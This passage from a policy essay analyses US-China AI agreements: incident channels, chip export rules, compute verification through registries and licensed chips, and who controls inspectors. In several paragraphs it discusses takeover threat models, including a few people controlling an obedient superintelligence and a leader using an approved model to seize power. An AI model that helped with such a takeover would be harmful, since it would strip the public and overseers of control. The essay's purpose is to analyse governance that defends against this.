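The incident channel is more practical, but it passes on only what a government knows and chooses to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. American law does not yet reliably require such reports, since SB 53 probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. China would also have no way to tell, if the United States reported no incidents, whether any had occurred.

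As of late November, no reported agreement between the two governments limits training or lets either side inspect the other's data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the relationship may not allow much more than September's modest results. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Such rules may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could eventually replace some export bans, because America could sell chips if it could check how they were used. The leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according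 to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Who would control the inspectors?

A system that can switch off dangerous chips can also shut down a rival's hospitals and banks if they run on the same chips. A government could use a register of AI researchers to intimidate them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first make the main decisions for everyone else, and each could keep its existing AI for domestic surveillance.

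Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk but think the current path is worse. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new government powers now to guard against a distant danger.

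How much power verification gives the people who run it depends heavily on which methods states choose. A registry and power meters give inspectors information, whereas chips that need a licence also let somebody stop them from running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also suggest a version of licensing in which the foreign inspector sees every licence but cannot refuse one. States could begin with methods that only provide information, giving up rapid enforcement to avoid giving anyone the ability to shut down the world's data centres.

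None of these methods would stop a government from misusing the AI that an agreement allows. Inspectors could confirm that every training run was legal while a president used an approved model to seize power.

### Is it already too late?

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that this could change. They wanted the plan in place before anyone trained a model able to automate much of AI research. Once such models exist, inspectors also have to control how people use them, because a country could obey every limit on training while it used its models to develop better algorithms. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic suggests that this problem has begun.

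The technical methods are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one of the leading kinds of verification hardware, and announced a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related work. At most, that adds up to $14.1 million, enough to buy about 470 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

An agreement could still be useful even if it only gained time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system can permanently prevent violations, since computing keeps getting cheaper. They would use verification to watch the most capable systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build similar systems. That works for cyberattacks, where people can repair software in advance. It works less well for takeover unless the agreement also lets somebody stop a dangerous system, because the first one might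 be among those being watched.

Each government could protect whistleblowers and begin recording where new chips go without waiting for a treaty or new technology. Every year without a registry adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find.
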